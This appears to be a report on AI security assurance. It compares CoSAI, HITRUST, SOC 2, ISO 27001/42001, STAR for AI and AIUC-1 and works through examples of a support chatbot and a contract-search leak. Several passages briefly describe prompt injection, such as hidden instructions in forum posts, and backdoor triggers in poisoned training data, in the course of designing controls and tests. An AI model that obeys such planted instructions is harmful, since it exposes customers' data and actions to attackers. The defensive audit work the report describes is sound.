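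CoSAI's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider must keep its customers' systems isolated from each other, and the application developer must check inputs and limit the data the chatbot can reach. The organization that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may use.

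CoSAI doesn't always follow its own principle. It marks retrieved documents as "Shared" for applications on a rented platform. Its main matrix also labels all five layers "Provider-managed" for every type of service, even where it makes the customer fully accountable. A company that read only the provider's rows could conclude that it inherits every control, even for a model it runs itself on rented servers.

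CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to laws and contracts, so calling a model provider accountable doesn't oblige it to do anything. The company that deals with the public may have to pay even if the model provider is called accountable. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which a court ordered an airline to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its bereavement policy.

### What a company can inherit

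HITRUST labels each of the 44 AI security requirements in its certification by how far an application provider can inherit it, that is, rely on a supplier's assessed control.

| Class | Number | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inheritable | 4 | Restrict access to the model | The platform provider may be solely responsible |
| Partly inheritable | 21 | Log inputs and outputs | Each company does it for its own part of the system |
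| Not inheritable | 19 | Let people intervene in the model's actions | The application provider is solely responsible |
| | | Assign responsibility for AI systems | Each company has to do it separately |
| | | Agree on security terms | Both companies have to do it together |

The 25 requirements that are at least partly inheritable make up 57% of the total. HITRUST puts the figure at 85% for health care companies that rely on a certified cloud provider in an ordinary assessment, so the company that builds an AI application has to do more of the work itself.

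The 57% is also a maximum, because a company can inherit a requirement only if its AI supplier participates in HITRUST's inheritance program and has an assessment that includes that requirement.

The split between full and partial inheritance is less certain than the total. HITRUST marks 13 requirements as fully inheritable and 12 as partly inheritable in its individual entries, which also adds up to 25. The split matters to a company planning an assessment because the company has to operate part of any requirement that is only partly inheritable.

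Some of the "fully" labels are also misleading. HITRUST marks the requirement to check data for signs of poisoning as fully inheritable, but the requirement covers both training data and documents that a chatbot retrieves. A model provider can check its own training data, but it has never seen the application provider's documents. HITRUST notes that full inheritance may apply only to the parts for which the supplier is solely responsible, but a company that relied on the label could leave its documents unchecked. The entry on encrypting traffic to and from the model is inconsistent. HITRUST marks it as fully inheritable because it may be "the sole responsibility of the AI application provider", which is the company that would be inheriting it.

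### Suppliers and customers in SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 reports deal with suppliers differently. Suppose a company sells scheduling software and has a support chatbot that uses a model on a cloud platform. The company can carve the platform out of its report. When it describes its own controls, it then mentions the platform's service and lists the controls it assumes the platform has, but the accountant doesn't test the platform's controls.

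The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the description includes the supplier's relevant controls and the accountant examines them too. This requires the supplier's cooperation, which a large cloud company is unlikely to give a customer with 40 employees.

A SOC 2 report can list complementary user entity controls, which customers must operate for the service to be secure. A platform's report might assume that customers keep their access keys secret and promptly remove former employees' accounts. If a software company using the platform publishes a key by mistake and a thief uses it, the platform's report can still be accurate.

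HITRUST's inheritance makes the supplier's results part of the customer's own assessment, while a carve-out requires readers to get the supplier's report themselves. A chain of clinics seeking assurance about the whole chatbot might need reports from the software company, the platform and the laboratory that trained the model. Companies usually share these reports only with customers and prospective customers, so the clinics may get only the software company's.

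### Six controls for a support chatbot

The software company's chatbot sends requests to the model through an API. The chatbot searches the company's help articles and customer forum posts, and it can look up a clinic's account and change the clinic's opening hours. The table divides six controls among the companies, first for this arrangement and then for one where the software company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers.

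| Control | Model reached through an API | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data checks | The laboratory checks training data; the software company checks its articles and forum posts | The laboratory's checks can't be repeated; the software company tests the model and checks its own documents |
| Input filtering | The platform blocks common attacks; the software company looks for those aimed at its tools and documents | The software company runs every filter |
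| Logging | The platform logs requests to the model; the software company logs users, documents and tool calls | The software company logs everything |
| Access to weights | The laboratory and the platform restrict it | The software company protects its copy |
| Tool permissions | The software company sets them | No change |
| Incident notice | Each company has a response plan; contracts set deadlines for notice | The software company has to watch for the laboratory's announcements |

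Logging shows why a control can be only partly inheritable. HITRUST requires logs to record the exact input and output, time, user account, request origin and model version. The platform's logs may attribute every request to the software company's single account, in which case they don't identify the clinic. The software company knows which clinic made the request, but not the exact model version unless the platform reports it. An investigator would probably need both logs and a shared request number to match them.

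HITRUST and CoSAI disagree somewhat about who is responsible for controlling an AI system's use of tools. HITRUST makes the application provider solely responsible for limiting what a model can access and do. CoSAI gives agent platform providers the main responsibility for safety controls around tools and application developers a supporting role. These positions are compatible if the application provider sets the limits and the platform enforces them. For example, a platform can block a receptionist's request to change another clinic's hours, but the application provider has to set that rule because only it knows that the receptionist shouldn't be able to make the change.

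Deadlines for incident notice add up when several companies are involved. After a leak, the laboratory might have 72 hours to tell the platform, the platform another 72 to tell the software company, and the software company 48 to tell the clinics. A clinic could wait eight days to hear about the leak even though every company met its deadline. The software company should therefore check its suppliers' deadlines before promising one to its customers.

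### Running the model in-house

Running an open-weight model gives the software company more control over daily operation. Conversations stay on its own servers, and the model doesn't change until the company installs another version. But the company also has to secure the software that runs the model and, CoSAI warns, provide all the guardrails and monitoring itself.

The company has little reason to keep a public model's weights secret, but it still has to prevent anyone from replacing or altering its copy. If it fine-tunes the model on old support conversations, keeping the new weights secret does matter, because they may reveal what clinics wrote.

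The company can also inherit much less. HITRUST requires checking the signatures or checksums of downloaded models and inspecting the models for exploitable weaknesses. The company now has to do both itself, and a matching checksum wouldn't rule out poisoned training data.

HITRUST's requirement to evaluate suppliers applies to "external commercial providers", and a company could argue that a laboratory that gives its model away isn't one. The free model might then get less scrutiny than a paid one, even though its publisher may have no contract with the company and no duty to warn it about problems.

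### Controls that nobody owns

A control can end up without an owner when each company assumes that another is responsible for it. The software company's SOC 2 report might list input filtering as the platform's responsibility, while the platform's report lists it as the customer's. Both companies' auditors could give favorable opinions even though the chatbot has no input filter. The software company can find such gaps by comparing the two lists line by line.

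Retrieved documents are another likely gap. Suppose an attacker posts a message on the customer forum with hidden instructions for the chatbot. The platform delivers the text to the model and might catch some attacks, but its provider doesn't know which sources are trustworthy. The software company chose to include the forum, so it should be accountable for what the chatbot retrieves from it. CoSAI's "Shared" label makes it less clear who is accountable. When two companies share a control, it is better to split it into two, each with one owner. The platform provider could own a filter for known attacks, and the software company's head of support could be responsible for approving sources and removing bad posts.

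Model updates can also fall between companies. A laboratory tests a new version in general, but not with the software company's instructions, documents and tools. HITRUST requires companies to test and approve model changes and to review the supplier's release notes, which only works if the supplier announces the change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to ask how a customer maintains assurance when a supplier updates or retrains a model. The software company could answer with a control like this:

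> The chatbot uses a fixed model version wherever the platform offers one. Before the version changes, the head of support engineering approves the results of tests with 200 saved conversations and 50 injection attempts. Every Monday, an automatic test repeats 90 of the conversations, and an engineer investigates any wrong answer the same day.

The weekly test is for changes that nobody announced. If a change spoils 5% of answers, and the saved conversations are typical and independent, the chance that 90 of them include at least one bad answer is

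1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%.

With 30 conversations it would be only 79%. The test would probably miss a change that affects one answer in 1,000, and it can't detect a hidden weakness that only an attacker's input would reveal.

### When the model provider discloses little

CoSAI suggests that buyers ask a model provider for its model card (a summary of what a model is for and how it performs), training data documents, bias evaluations, results of simulated attacks, and a list of software components. It suggests they ask a cloud platform for a SOC 2 report, a summary of penetration tests, and commitments on incidents. These requests are sensible, but a company with 40 employees will often have to accept a large supplier's standard contract and whatever documents it already publishes.

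HITRUST offers little help when a model's documentation is thin. It requires a review of the model card before deployment, but a company could meet that requirement by reading a two-paragraph card. HITRUST doesn't specify what to do if the card leaves out security.

A small buyer can instead assume that any supplier control without evidence is absent and estimate the possible harm. If the laboratory published nothing about training-data checks, the software company would assume the model has a hidden trigger and obeys anyone who knows it. That person could use the chatbot to look up accounts and change opening hours. The company's own servers should therefore limit each session to the logged-in clinic's account and email the clinic after every change. These compensating controls would work whether or not the laboratory had checked its data.

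If the company can't find out how long the platform stores conversations, it should likewise assume they are kept indefinitely and remove patients' names before sending anything. Software will miss some names, so the company should also tell clinics not to include patient details in support questions.

Microsoft recommends that organizations start with finished AI applications such as its Copilot products, because these require less expertise to run and secure. Microsoft sells these products, but the advice is probably still good for a company without security staff. But CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model and dependence on the supplier's safety systems among the risks of finished applications.

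Buyers have some bargaining power before they commit to a supplier. Several cloud platforms offer models from more than one laboratory, so the software company could test two or three with its saved conversations and choose the best-documented one that performs well enough. If none is documented well enough for a particular use, such as handling patient records, the company should not use the chatbot for it.

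## Bringing AI systems into SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 audits

The clinics in the last section might ask their software supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certificate. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 apply to all kinds of information systems, so auditors have to fit AI features into them. ISO 42001 is specific to AI, but it covers how an organization manages AI rather than how well a model resists attack.

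### What each audit examines

A SOC 2 report contains a company's description of its system, the controls the company chose, and an independent accountant's opinion on them. The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and a company adds the other categories to suit its services and customers, according to the security consultancy Tevora.

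The SOC 2 criteria are general. CC6.1, for example, calls for access safeguards that protect information, but the company decides which ones to use. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which are characteristics to consider under each criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't need a control for every point as long as its controls materially meet the criterion.

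There are two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a page by a firm that helps companies prepare, advises many companies to go directly to Type 2.

The first section's 30-day review of access to model weights shows the difference. For Type 1, an accountant could read the procedure and inspect one completed review. For Type 2, the accountant would choose several months and ask for each month's records. If the July review never took place, the report would list an exception. The accountant might still give a favorable opinion overall, so customers should read the test results as well as the opinion.

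An ISO 27001 certificate usually lasts three years, and auditors visit every year. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, people and routines the company uses to find its information security risks and decide what to do about them. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls. The company compares its own controls with that list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it left out any Annex A controls.

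ISO 42001, published in December 2023, does the same for AI. According to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026), it has the same layout as ISO 27001, and its own Annex A contains 38 controls under nine themes. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the company considers how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, expect companies to complete it before the risk assessment because it helps determine which risks to evaluate. Both work at Schellman, an audit firm that certifies companies against the standard.

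They also tell companies to work out early whether they are a user, provider or developer of AI, while Colby describes ISO 42001 as "Not role-based". Both are fair. A company's role affects how far each control applies to it, but unlike the AI Controls Matrix, ISO 42001 doesn't assign an owner to each control.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a described system | Management of information security | Management of AI |
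| Starting list | Trust Services Criteria | Annex A, 93 controls | Annex A, 38 controls |
| Who selects the controls | The company | The company | The company |
| Result | An accountant's opinion, with test results in Type 2 | A certificate for a stated scope | A certificate for a stated scope |

### Why none of them certifies a model as secure

In all three audits, the company sets much of the standard it has to meet. Suppose two companies sell the same assistant. One lets it obey at most 1% of injected instructions, and the other accepts 20%. Both could get an ISO 42001 certificate if they followed the required process and their managers approved the remaining risk. In SOC 2, the accountant judges the controls against the company's commitments to customers, so the company has less to prove if it made few commitments about its assistant.

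Auditors examine how a company manages its AI model rather than the model itself. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA notes that an ISO 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. For SOC 2, the website State of AI quotes guidance from the accounting firm Linford & Co that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI". They can provide assurance on the controls around the AI. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company tested its model for bias without giving an opinion on whether the results were fair.

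It is sensible that these audits do not certify a model as secure. To do so, an auditor would need an agreed measure of security and tests whose results hold for future attacks, and neither exists for prompt injection.

### Where AI enters the audit

The auditor first has to find out where the company uses AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session announcement, lists service delivery, the operation of controls, software development, monitoring and suppliers as possible areas. An assistant that customers use is part of the service, so the company should include it in the system description, along with its model, the model's supplier and the data the assistant searches. A coding assistant that only developers use matters to the audit mainly for how the company reviews their code.

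AI that operates a control needs the most care. If a model approves employees' requests for access to production servers, a screenshot showing that the model is switched on is weak evidence that the control works. The auditor could instead check 40 of the model's decisions against the company's access policy.

The next step is the risk assessment. Manimbo and Sigman expect an ISO 42001 applicant to keep a risk register, show it to the auditor and continue to update it. A single entry reading "AI: medium" would be as hard to check as "model theft" was in the first section, so the company needs a separate entry for each harmful event, with an owner and a decision about how to handle it.

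Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends working AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework, so a company keeps the same criteria and adds controls under them. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 also allow controls from outside their annexes, so a company can take some from the AI Controls Matrix or NIST's overlays. The records these controls produce then serve as the audit evidence.

### One customer's contract in another customer's answer

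A hypothetical company's software stores supplier contracts for 200 business customers, and its AI assistant answers questions about those contracts. The company splits each contract into passages, labels each passage with the customer's number and keeps them all in one index. When a customer asks a question, a search service finds the closest matching passages with that customer's number, and the model uses them to write its answer.

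In May, an engineer adds a second search, with looser settings, for questions that return fewer than three passages, but forgets to apply the label. A manager at a hotel chain then asks about a window-cleaning contract, which the chain does not have. The second search finds a passage from a hospital's contract, and the assistant gives the hospital's price as the hotel chain's.

The model did what it normally does, and it couldn't tell whose contract it was reading. Instructing it never to reveal other customers' data would therefore have been a weak control. The company needs one that applies before any text reaches the model:

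> The search service takes the customer's number from the login session and rejects any search without it. Before each release and every night, an automated test runs 300 questions from two test accounts, including 100 that the account's own contracts cannot answer. If the service returns a passage from any other account, the release stops or the assistant shuts down, and the head of search investigates the same day.

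The table shows where each part of this control belongs.

| Task | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | Records to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | CC3.2 | Clause 6.1.2 | Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 | Risk register, impact assessment |
| Separate customers' data | CC6.1 | A.8.3 | No specific control | Search settings, refused searches |
| Test changes | CC8.1 | A.8.29, A.8.32 | A.6.2.4 | Change tickets, test results |
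| Detect a leak | CC7.2 | A.8.16 | A.6.2.6 | Nightly results, alerts |
| Respond and tell customers | CC7.4 | A.5.26 | A.8.4 | Incident record, notices sent |

If the company had only ordinary release approval and testing in May, without this control, the three audits would have different chances of finding the error.

In a Type 2 examination, the accountant might select 25 releases from a list of the year's 140, which gives about an 18% chance of including the faulty one. Even if it is included, its ticket may show an approval and passed tests, because nobody had written a test for the second search. The change control would have worked as described, but it would not have stopped the leak.

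The accountant would do better to test the separation directly, by logging in to one test account and asking about contracts that exist only in the other. The accountant needs some understanding of the product to choose these questions, because a question with plenty of good matches never triggers the second search. If the report includes the confidentiality category, the accountant also has to consider C1.1, which covers identifying and maintaining confidential information. That is another reason to ask where copies of the contracts are.

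An ISO 27001 auditor would probably start with the risk register. If its only relevant entry is "unauthorized access to the contract database", the auditor should ask about the index, which holds a second copy of the contracts. The statement of applicability will almost certainly include A.8.3, on restricting access to information, so the auditor can ask how the company applies it to the assistant. If a customer has already reported the leak, clause 10.2 requires the company to look for the cause and for similar problems elsewhere, so restoring the label in one search would not be enough if a third search also lacked it.

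The ISO 42001 auditor would read the impact assessment. The hospital's bargaining position could suffer, the hotel manager might act on a wrong price, and some contracts name individuals. Given these risks, the company might decide to block any release that exposes even one passage from another customer. The auditor could then ask for the test results under A.6.2.4, which covers verifying and validating AI systems. But none of the 38 controls is specifically about keeping customers' data apart, so a company that worked only from ISO 42001's annex could write an excellent assessment and still lack this safeguard, the most important one. The standard expects companies to add whatever controls their risks require, and a company that already has ISO 27001 can use A.8.3 from that standard.

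### Models that change and answers that vary

A Type 2 opinion covers a whole period, but the AI system may change during that time. If the accountant tests an assistant in March and the company switches to a new model in September, the March results are weak evidence about the last few months of the year. ISO auditors may visit only once a year, so a company could deploy and retire a model between visits. ISO 42001 requires companies to repeat their risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but the company decides which changes are significant.

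An auditor testing CC8.1 normally samples from the company's own list of changes, which won't include a model update that the supplier made without notice. A better check is to compare the logs with the company's change tickets. If each log entry records the model version, and the year's entries contain four versions but the company has tickets for only three, the auditor has found a change that nobody approved. The same comparison works for the assistant's standing instructions, which staff at some companies can edit on a web page without code review.

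The contract index is harder, because it changes whenever a customer uploads a file and nobody could approve every upload. The auditor should test the step that labels the passages. If that step works reliably, the number of uploads doesn't matter much.

Auditors often repeat a company's test to see whether they get the same result. In the contract example, they should compare the passages that the search service returns, since a repeated question normally returns the same passages unless the index or search settings change. The model's answers can vary between runs. One answer might mention the hospital's price and another might omit it, even though the model received the hospital's passage both times.

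Sometimes the auditor needs to test the assistant's answers themselves. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to give legal advice, so it asks 200 questions that invite such advice and finds four failures. The auditor asks the same 200 and finds nine. The difference could be chance and isn't necessarily an exception. If an assistant fails 3% of the time, two tests of this size will differ by at least five failures nearly one time in five. The company and the auditor should therefore agree before testing on the number of questions and the highest acceptable number of failures. If the limit is six, the auditor's nine is a failed test, and the company can't dismiss it as bad luck, though it can still run a larger test to get a better estimate of the failure rate.

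These audits require auditors who understand AI systems. KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the considerations for SOC reports. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, raises a broader concern about the quality of SOC 2 work. It asks the accountants who review other firms' work to watch for risks as firms take on more of these examinations. A firm that is already short of time is unlikely to think of questions that would lead to a second search.

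### Scopes that leave the AI feature out

A company can pass any of these audits without an auditor examining the AI product that a customer is buying. The contract company might have written its SOC 2 system description in 2023 and launched the assistant as a "beta" in 2025, while the description still covered only the database and the website. Its ISO 27001 certificate might name the contract platform but not the subsidiary that built the assistant. An ISO 42001 certificate covers AI by definition, but not necessarily the product being bought. CEPA reports that large companies including AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified parts of their AI operations.

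A company might reasonably choose a narrow scope to get one product through its first audit before adding others, or because a feature is so new that no records exist. But the contract company would find it hard to defend leaving out its assistant, which reads the same contracts that the audit is supposed to protect. A SOC 2 description must not omit information relevant to the system it describes, and if the contracts are in scope, a second way to reach them is clearly relevant.

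Customers can usually check from documents whether an audit covered a product's AI assistant. Manimbo and Sigman write that ISO 42001 certification involves "the explicit naming of those AI systems and components within scope", so a customer should look for the product's name. For ISO 27001, the customer can ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability. In a SOC 2 report, the description should mention the assistant, its index and the model's supplier, and the customer should check whether the company carved that supplier out. The customer should also ask when the assistant launched. If it launched in November and the report covers January to December, the accountant had at most two months of its records to test.

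### What the AICPA has proposed

SOC 2 examinations still use criteria from 2017, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft replacement, which Umesh (2026) describes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements where the AICPA thinks an area needs more attention. Its new points of focus on AI include prompt-based attacks, data poisoning, AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of letting AI make decisions automatically.

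The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. Companies may adopt them earlier, but some customers may not see a report based on them until late 2028.

The AI material would help most by giving accountants a reason to ask about these subjects. But it consists of points of focus, and if the AICPA keeps its present approach, a company won't need a control for each one. An application provider could have no specific control for prompt manipulation and still get a favorable opinion if the accountant decided its other controls met the criteria. Making a few of the points mandatory for companies whose AI handles customers' data would be a stronger change.

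A second proposal followed in November, covering what a company must put in its system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This one may matter more for AI, because the description determines what the accountant examines. A requirement to list every AI feature that can reach customers' data would make an omission like the contract company's much harder.

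The AICPA has also started work on separate AI assurance. It is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, and expects to launch it fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* that in December the AICPA put Pawlicki, who had spoken for it on the SOC 2 draft, in charge of coordinating its AI work.

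Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that an October practice aid advises auditors of financial statements to find out early in an engagement how far a company relies on AI. The aid is not SOC 2 guidance, but SOC 2 accountants would do well to follow the same advice.

### Who may issue an ISO 42001 certificate

ISO writes the standards, private certification bodies audit companies against them, and accreditation bodies check whether the certification bodies are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, because an auditor experienced in factory safety may not know how to assess training data.

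Accreditation for ISO 42001 began before the new standard was ready. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, which received its own the following May. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first body, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. By September, the joint accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four bodies, including the Australian-owned company described in Lagonsin (2026), *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

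A customer who receives an ISO 42001 certificate should check that an accredited body issued it, since unaccredited consultants can issue them too. Accreditation is evidence that the auditors were qualified, but an accredited certificate can still have a narrow scope.

ISO also published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to a record from Serbia's standards body (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). The standard describes security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It is guidance, so companies can't get certified against it.

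ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats to AI systems, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each, according to a page on ISO27001security, a site about the ISO 27000 family of standards. The standard's annexes map the attacks to assets and to stages of an AI system's life. A company that follows ISO 27001 could go through the list once a year and either enter each threat in its risk register or record why it doesn't apply. An auditor might reasonably ask a company without such records how it looked for AI risks.

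The list wouldn't have helped much with the contract leak, which happened because the company's engineer forgot a label. ISO27001security criticizes the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding bugs, accidents and insiders. The company would need to look for mistakes like this one in its ordinary risk assessment.

### Extending existing audits or adding separate ones

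The contract leak is a good argument for extending the audits companies already have. Preventing it takes access restrictions and tested releases, which security auditors have examined for years. Separate audits could even create a gap if the AI auditor and the ISO 27001 auditor each assumed the other was covering the index.

Extending an existing audit to cover AI is also cheaper than running a separate one. CEPA warns that small suppliers may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors that overlapping AI standards require. Manimbo and Sigman suggest interviewing a company's risk committee once about privacy, security and AI, instead of in three separate meetings. Companies that already have a risk process, internal audits and management reviews can often adapt them for ISO 42001.

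Advocates of separate audits reply that general ones let the company and the auditor decide too much. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 vs. HITRUST’s AI Frameworks* (2025), the audit firm BARR Advisory notes that ISO 42001 covers many AI risks other than security, whereas HITRUST's AI assessment consists of 44 specific security controls. A buyer worried about attackers may therefore learn less from an ISO 42001 certificate than they would expect from its name.

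Some separate programs also test what the AI does. KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI products and reported more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks. A SOC 2 auditor would have no reason to look at such tests unless the company had made them one of its controls. AIUC-1 also changes every quarter, while the SOC 2 criteria may not mention prompt manipulation at any point from 2022 to the end of 2027.

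Nearly everyone in this debate sells audits. *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a paper by CPA Canada with the AICPA, presents accountants as uniquely placed to provide AI assurance, and both associations have an interest in that claim because they represent accountants. This doesn't make either side wrong, but a company should base its decision on what could go wrong with its own product.

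The contract company should start by extending its existing audit. It should name the assistant in its SOC 2 description and ISO 27001 scope, add the index to its risk register, and make the nightly test one of its controls. An ISO 42001 certificate would add little protection against this leak. It would be more useful to an employer with a résumé-screening tool, where the people most at risk are applicants, because neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 audits are designed to consider whether the tool treats them fairly.

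A separate technical assessment is worth the money when the AI's own actions could do serious damage, as with an agent that pays invoices. A company chooses its own SOC 2 controls, so it could also include attack tests by outsiders. The accountant would then check that the tests took place and that the company fixed the problems they found. This would probably cost less than another certificate, but customers would have to read the test description to judge how demanding the tests were.

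## Certification programs for AI security

In SOC 2 and ISO audits, companies choose most of their own controls. Three AI security programs give them less choice. The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, HITRUST certifies deployed AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1.

| | STAR for AI | HITRUST AI Security Certification | AIUC-1 |
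|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A provider's answers about its AI controls; at Level 2, also its management of AI | A deployed AI system | An AI agent |
| Who checks | Nobody, or an automated system; at Level 2, also an ISO 42001 auditor | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | AIUC tests the agent, and an accredited auditor checks the controls |
| Scoring | Pass or fail on the automated check | Average of at least 83 or 62 out of 100 | Pass and fail rates for each type of risk |
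| Validity | Usually three years for Level 2's ISO certificate | One or two years | One year, with new tests every quarter |
| Main omission | Tests of the AI system | Fairness, privacy, safety and how staff use AI | Most general IT security |

### STAR for AI

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI*, a company reaches Level 1 by completing the AI-CAIQ, the questionnaire that accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, and submitting it to the STAR Registry. Nobody outside the company has to check the answers. They are still useful to buyers because the registry is public, so all of a supplier's customers can see any exaggerated answers.

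A company can also submit its questionnaire to an automated system called Valid-AI-ted and receive an enhanced Level 1 if the questionnaire passes. Such a system can probably catch vague or incomplete answers, but it scores only what the company wrote, so it would probably miss the one model left in pickle format in the earlier example.

Level 2 requires an ISO 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that passed the automated check. Colby describes it as a third-party assessment by an organization that the Alliance has authorized, but the only outside audit in the Alliance's own description is the one for ISO 42001, which covers how the company manages AI. So even at Level 2, nobody outside the company has to test whether its controls from the AI Controls Matrix work. A buyer should also check that the certificate and questionnaire cover the same product, since a company might have a certificate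 for its fraud-detection service and submit a questionnaire about its chatbot.

The Alliance also gives a badge to companies that sign its AI Trustworthy Pledge, which commits them to a set of high-level principles. Buyers can't take the badge as evidence that a company has achieved either level.

The number of companies that have joined is unclear because the Alliance gives no separate count for AI. The more than 3,400 assessments it advertises cover the whole STAR program, including ordinary cloud services.

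In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings on its STAR registry. The Alliance doesn't test agents itself. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), for a company that sells customer service agents, has an entry for version 1.0 of AIUC-1 dated 22 July 2025. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, so a buyer who finds an entry older than that should ask for the renewed certificate.

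### HITRUST's 13 threats and 44 requirements

HITRUST certifies only deployed AI systems, and only for the organization that provides them. A laboratory can't certify a model it has built but not deployed, and a hospital can't certify a product it buys. HITRUST gives the example of a job board whose staff paste résumés into a commercial chatbot by hand. The job board isn't eligible because it has an AI-enabled process but no AI system of its own. A software vendor whose product automatically sends customer reviews to a rented model is eligible, even if it never trained or tuned the model.

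HITRUST chose its requirements to address 13 threats:

- denial of service
- evasion, model extraction, prompt injection, and model inversion (recovering training data from a model's outputs)
- poisoning of data and of models
- compromised models or code, and compromised training datasets, from suppliers
- four problems of language models: confabulation (false statements presented as fact), excessive agency (more power than the task needs), disclosure of sensitive information, and harmful code

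The number of HITRUST requirements depends on the type of AI and on whether the model's design and parameters are confidential. It also depends on whether the company trained or tuned the model on confidential or regulated data, or added such data to its prompts through retrieval.

| Type of AI | Neither | Confidential data only | Confidential model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
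| Predictive | 36 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Generative | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

Every system has the same 27 base requirements. Predictive AI adds nine, and generative AI adds those nine and another five:

27 + 9 + 5 = 41.

For generative AI, confidential data adds three requirements, on encryption, data minimization and robustness. A confidential model adds two, on encryption and data minimization. When both are confidential, the total is 44 requirements rather than 46, presumably because the two for the model are already among the three for the data.

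The predictive row doesn't follow this pattern. Confidential data adds two requirements instead of three, and both answers together add four, as if none of the requirements overlapped. HITRUST doesn't explain the difference, so a company with a predictive model should plan from the list that HITRUST's assessment software generates for it.

A company with several models answers based on its most sensitive one. For example, a company that runs a public model and a confidential one must answer yes to the question about confidential models.

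### What scores of 83 and 62 mean

HITRUST originally offered the AI assessment only as an addition to one of its general security assessments. The smallest, the e1, has 44 requirements, and the i1 has 182. The r2 is the most demanding, and its number of requirements varies by company. HITRUST calls the AI portion ai1 when a company adds it to an e1 or i1, and ai2 when added to an r2. To be certified, a company must average at least 83 across its AI requirements for ai1, or 62 for ai2, and also earn the certificate for the general assessment.

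The scores come from up to five levels of maturity. For example, one requirement is to identify AI-specific threats before deploying a new model, at least every six months, and after any AI security incident, and to record them in a register. The five levels are:

- Policy: the company has a rule that staff must do this.
- Procedure: it has instructions for how to do it.
- Implemented: a sample of the register shows that staff did it.
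- Measured: the company checks how well the process works, for instance by counting threats that the register missed.
- Managed: it has a process for fixing the problems it finds.

In an e1 or i1, HITRUST scores only implementation. In an r2 it scores all five levels, which count for 15, 20, 40, 10 and 15 points respectively. A company that does everything required but never measures the results would therefore score

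15 + 20 + 40 = 75,

which is comfortably above 62. So the lower pass mark doesn't make ai2 easier than ai1, because the company also has to earn points for its documents and measurements.

A company can reach either pass mark with safeguards missing. Suppose a company with 44 requirements fully implements 37 and ignores the other seven. Its ai1 average is 37 ÷ 44, or 84%, which is enough to pass. The seven could include input filtering and limits on what the model can access. HITRUST may require a corrective action plan for them, but the company could still get its certificate. In an ai2 assessment, a company with perfect scores for policies and procedures could pass with an average of 68% on implementation. HITRUST issues both a short certification letter and a full report, so a buyer should ask for the report and check the requirements that matter most for the product.

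An outside assessor does the testing, and HITRUST reviews a sample of the work before deciding whether to grant certification. This central review should make results more consistent between assessors than if each firm issued its own certificates.

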